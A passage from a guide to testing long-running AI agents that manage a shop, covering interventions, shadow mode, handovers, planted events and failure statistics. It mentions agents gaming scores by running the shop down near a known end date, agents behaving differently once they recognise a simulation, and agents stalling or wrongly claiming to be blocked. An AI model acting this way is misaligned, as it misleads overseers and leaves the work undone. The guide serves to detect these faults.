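| Help | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or takeover | The owner rewrites a refund email | Intervention |
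| Hint | The owner asks whether the agent has checked the returns policy | Intervention |
| Approval agreed in advance | An order above the spending limit | Time only, unless the owner refuses or changes it |
| Answer to a question | Which of two rules applies | Time only if nobody else could know; otherwise an intervention |
| Automatic prompt | Software restarts an agent that has stopped | Part of the agent, with a separate count |
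| Physical work | Packing parcels | Time, with the same staff for everyone compared |

Automatic prompts are easy to overlook. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the software sends an agent back to work up to six times if it stops too early. The agents in Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) got a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals. Such prompts are fine if the owner will keep using them, but an agent tested with them may do worse when employed without them. Andon Labs also found that reminders about profit, from staff or well-meaning customers, kept its agents on track.

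The owner should also record the time spent watching. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) measures an overseer's total burden by adding the burden of watching to that of intervening. An owner who reads every email without changing any has made no interventions but hasn't saved much work.

The count also depends on how quickly people step in. Agents sometimes recover from errors by themselves, and *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and Chen, 2026) recommends saving interventions for errors the agent is unlikely to recover from alone. A simple rule for the shop is to step in at once if the mistake is irreversible or could hurt a customer, and otherwise to wait until the next review.

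### What published intervention rates can tell an owner

Some companies publish intervention rates for agents already in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code. The company behind the coding tool Cursor reports how often the tool's automatic review of risky actions interrupts the user. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on 86 deployed systems.

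| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own staff | Human interventions per session | 5.4 in August 2025, 3.3 in December |
| Anthropic, all users | Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Cursor | Chats with at least one interruption | About 7% |
| *Measuring Agents in Production* | Agents that run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% |

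The rates have different units, so they can't be ranked. Cursor's 7% is a share of chats, and Anthropic's 9% is a share of turns. If a user interrupted 9% of turns at random, 61% of ten-turn sessions would contain at least one interruption.

A low intervention rate can also mean that nobody is watching. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell, so the drop probably reflects a real improvement. Experienced users are more likely than new users to let Claude Code run without approving each action, yet they interrupt it more often. Some interruptions aren't corrections, since 7% happen because the user already has enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic also notes that customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

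None of these rates covers a month in a role. They are most useful as examples of what to specify: who intervened, why, and out of how many opportunities.

### Choose between simulation, shadow mode and live work

A simulation is cheap, and the owner can rerun it with one thing changed. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor websites and apps, plays back scheduled events at an adjustable speed. WaitBench, described in *The Agent Board* (2026), has a clock that jumps from one event to the next, so a day of waiting takes minutes. It also simulates a person who approves or rejects requests after a delay. *π-Bench* (2026) keeps one workspace through 20 sessions, and some of its later tasks depend on information from earlier ones.

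Simulations tend to be tidier than the work they imitate. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this matters by rebuilding a pharmaceutical company from real records. Agents did the same eight tasks with either the files an expert had picked, typically nine, or every file the employee could see, which was 775 for some positions. They met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the expert's files and 68.0% with all the files. Agents that found the right evidence did about equally well in both conditions, but agents with all the files found it less often. A simulated shop should therefore include the whole inbox, not just the messages relevant to the task.

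In shadow mode, the agent handles real cases alongside the person who does the job, but its decisions don't take effect. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, recommends shadow mode because it exposes missing data, false alarms and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. However, it can't show how the agent copes with its own mistakes, because the agent never has to work with their results. If the agent orders too little stock in September, the person's order arrives anyway, and the agent starts October with a well-stocked shop.

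Live work gives the most convincing evidence because the customers and consequences are real, but failures there also do the most damage. An owner can limit the damage by handing over work in stages. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a process that first records what staff do, then has the system propose actions that staff accept or override, and then automates selected steps. A person can keep reviewing the action that closes a case until the system is reliable enough.

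For the shop, simulation suits rare and dangerous events, such as product recalls. A month in shadow mode would show what the simulation left out, and a few months of live work with a spending limit would show whether the results hold up.

### Start some runs midway

A new manager takes over whatever the last one left, and agents are bad at this. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave five frontier coding agents work that another agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. Their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch, and an agent that did better than another from scratch could still do worse when taking over. The agents tended to treat the inherited work as settled and do only what seemed to be left. At the shop, such an agent might trust a note that March is reconciled and miss an invoice that somebody entered twice.

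The owner could prepare a sound copy of the shop in mid-August, a second copy with ten known faults, and a third in the state the agent left after several months of running it. All three should cover the same months so that the season doesn't affect the comparison. The agent shouldn't get a list of the faults or a warning that there are any.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) does something similar with agents that operate a computer. The agents resume from their own failed attempts without being warned, and they get one score for recognising that there is a problem and another for how much of the task they complete. The shop's owner should score these separately too. The agent also shouldn't get credit for what it inherited. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) judges the receiving agent on the requirements that still apply at the handoff. The equivalent for the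 shop is to value the stock and unpaid bills on the first day and subtract them from the result.

### Plant events that no instruction mentions

The most direct test of upkeep is to let something happen and see whether the agent finds it. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with six months of emails, chats, documents and business records. The agent has to work out what an employee owes others and do it. Across 120 tasks, 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1.

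A model could be good at finding work without being good at doing it. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one or two of the 120 tasks per run, the fewest of any model, but it stopped to ask or said it was blocked on 41% of the tasks it found, and ranked seventh. Claude Opus 5.5 missed about six but stopped on only 7%, and ranked first. Grok 4.7 treated 88% of the completed requests on its lists as still open. This didn't lower its score for completed work, but in a shop the same mistake could lead it to refund a customer twice.

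These tasks are easier to notice than a lot of upkeep, because most of them start with a request somewhere in the employee's files. So the owner should also plant some problems that appear only in the figures, such as a bad batch that doubles the returns of one product. Other events could come from the shop's past mishaps, preferably chosen by someone who didn't write the agent's checklist. WaitBench delivers some events early, late or twice, which is a good way to test whether an agent pays the same invoice twice.

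The plan should also include false leads and quiet weeks in which the right action is to do nothing. Otherwise, an agent that raises an alarm every morning would get a perfect score. Ten planted events give only a rough estimate, since finding eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate from 44% to 97%.

### Hide the end and value what is left

If the agent knows the last day, it can improve its score by letting the shop run down, as Vending-Bench 2 allows. The owner could withhold the date, but the agent may guess that a test will stop at the end of the year. The owner could instead end the run at random, for example with a one-in-six chance at the end of each month after the sixth. Telling the agent about this rule would not spoil the test.

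A random end doesn't remove the incentive entirely. With a one-in-six chance of stopping at the end of every month, a run still going in early September has a 58% chance of continuing into December, so an agent that maximised its expected score would value December's profits at only 58% of their full amount. The owner can correct this by having a competent person run the shop for two months afterwards and including those months in the agent's score, so that any empty shelves or angry suppliers the agent leaves behind count against it.

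The handover also tests the agent's records. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) lists handoffs between sessions, agents and model versions among the things to measure in long-running agents. If the person taking over has to spend the first week working out which refunds the shop has promised, the records weren't good enough.

### Run people in the same role

Without a person's result to compare with, the owner can't tell a weak agent from a difficult shop. The person should have the same starting state, information, spending limit and staff. A computer can simulate a year quickly, but a person would have to work the 760 hours assigned in it, which would cost $19,000 at $25 an hour. It would be cheaper to save the simulation at several points and have people run a single month from each, which would take about 63 hours per month.

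One comparison is rarely enough. In the invented year of logs, the manager earned an average of $250 a month more than the agent, but the monthly gap varied so much that the 95% interval runs from $630 more to $130 less, even assuming the months are independent. So a whole year in two identical shops wasn't enough to tell which was better at making money. Simulations help because the owner can give the person and the agent exactly the same customers and weather.

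Besides testing the agent and the manager separately, it is worth testing them together. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared several ways to decide how much stock to order. The best results came from people who made the final decision after seeing advice from both an AI model and a standard ordering algorithm. They did better than people who had only the algorithm, and than the algorithm and the model without a person.

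### How many faultless months are enough

Suppose serious failures arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a month. The chance of seeing none in $n$ months is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a faultless run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A faultless month therefore rules out only rates above three a month. To show that the agent has fewer than one serious failure a year, or 1/12 a month, the owner needs 36 faultless months. If the agent fails during the test, it takes longer:

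| Serious failures during the test | Upper bound on the monthly rate | Months needed to show fewer than one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 36 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 57 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 76 |

Even good agents often fail this test. An agent that has a serious failure every two years on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 36 months without one. For an agent that averages one every ten years, the chance is 74%. An owner who can't run such a long test could accept a weaker guarantee, or use spending limits and approvals to reduce the damage from the worst failures.

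### When parallel copies can replace a long run

At the current pace, METR's horizons would double ten times in 36 months, so nobody would still be using the model by the time the owner finished a three-year test. A faster test is to run 36 copies of the shop for a month each. If the failure rate is constant and the copies are independent, this gives the same bound as running one shop for three years. It works well for failures that can happen on any day and show up quickly, such as sending a customer the wrong refund.

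It works badly if problems build up. Suppose the agent's records slowly get worse, so that its rate of serious failures starts at zero and rises each month by 0.02 failures per month. The 36 one-month copies would have 0.36 failures between them on average, and a 70% chance of none. But a shop that kept this agent would have about 1.4 serious failures in the first year and 4.3 in the second. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that existing tests mostly score each session without regard to what the agent remembered or forgot from earlier ones, so most would miss this decline.

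Short copies also miss delayed consequences. A run that covers only September includes the order for Christmas stock but not the Christmas sales. Many of Wang and colleagues' failed runs would have looked fine if the test had stopped early.

Copies can share weaknesses too. If all 36 have the same suppliers and customers, they may all pass because none of them meets a dishonest supplier. With a correlation of 0.2 between copies, the usual correction for clustered samples reduces 36 copies to the equivalent of 4.5 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one failure a year to about eight. Varying the copies helps more than adding copies of the same shop.

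A reasonable compromise is to run a few copies of the agent for a full year and save their state every month. The owner can then start many shorter runs from the later states, which already contain the agent's old promises and mistakes. These runs provide more evidence about the eleventh month without repeating the first ten, though they can't reveal drift that takes longer than a year to appear.

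### How a test can mislead

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model before the run ends | The log lists several versions, and results jump on the day of a change |
| Someone changes the agent's software or instructions | The same model gets a different result on a saved week |
| The profit score rewards neglect of upkeep | Profit rises while unanswered messages, unpaid bills and empty shelves increase, or results drop after the handover |
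| The agent recognises the simulation | Its reasoning mentions a test, or it treats the same case differently in shadow mode |
| Operators quietly repair errors | What customers received differs from what the agent wrote, or staff hours exceed the recorded help |

Changes to the software are hard to avoid, because people naturally fix problems as they find them. The software often limits how long a task an agent can complete, according to Chen and colleagues in *The Horizon Gap*, so a small fix can matter as much as a new model. The owner can freeze everything, or accept updates and treat the test as a test of the whole service. If the owner accepts updates, faultless months under an old version are weak evidence about the new one.

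Software faults can also look like the agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the software had then produced a final answer that no agent wrote. Most of these failures had originally been attributed to one of the other agents.

The most common fault in these tests is probably that people fix the agent's mistakes without recording them, because they rarely want to let a customer down to keep the data clean. One of Andon Labs' vending agents drafted an email to MIT about licensing algorithms, at the request of a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend. A human reviewer was right to stop the email, but the mistake would not appear in a log of sent messages. The owner should keep the agent's original draft of everything and count the differences between those drafts and what went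 out.

### Reporting the result

The entries on the right are invented, and show how little space a full report needs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Role and standard | Example shop; at least $1,500 a month, fewer than one serious failure a year |
| Agent | Model, software version, tools and running cost; no changes during the test |
| Setting | Simulation, then one month in shadow mode and three months live |
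| Runs and starting states | 12 simulated runs of six months: four sound, four faulty, four from the agent's own earlier work |
| End | Random date; a person ran each shop for two months afterwards |
| Comparison with people | $200 a month less than three managers (95% interval: $450 less to $50 more) |
| Serious failures | Simulated: 2 in 72 months, upper bound 1.05 a year, so the standard is narrowly missed. Live: none in 3 months, upper bound one a month |
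| Planted events | Found 31 of 40 and repaired 24; 9 false alarms |
| Human help, live | 9 hints and 5 corrections; 11 hours in total, including watching |
| State at handover | 2 unrecorded promises, no unpaid bills, normal stock |
| Not tested | Drift beyond six months; a change of model |
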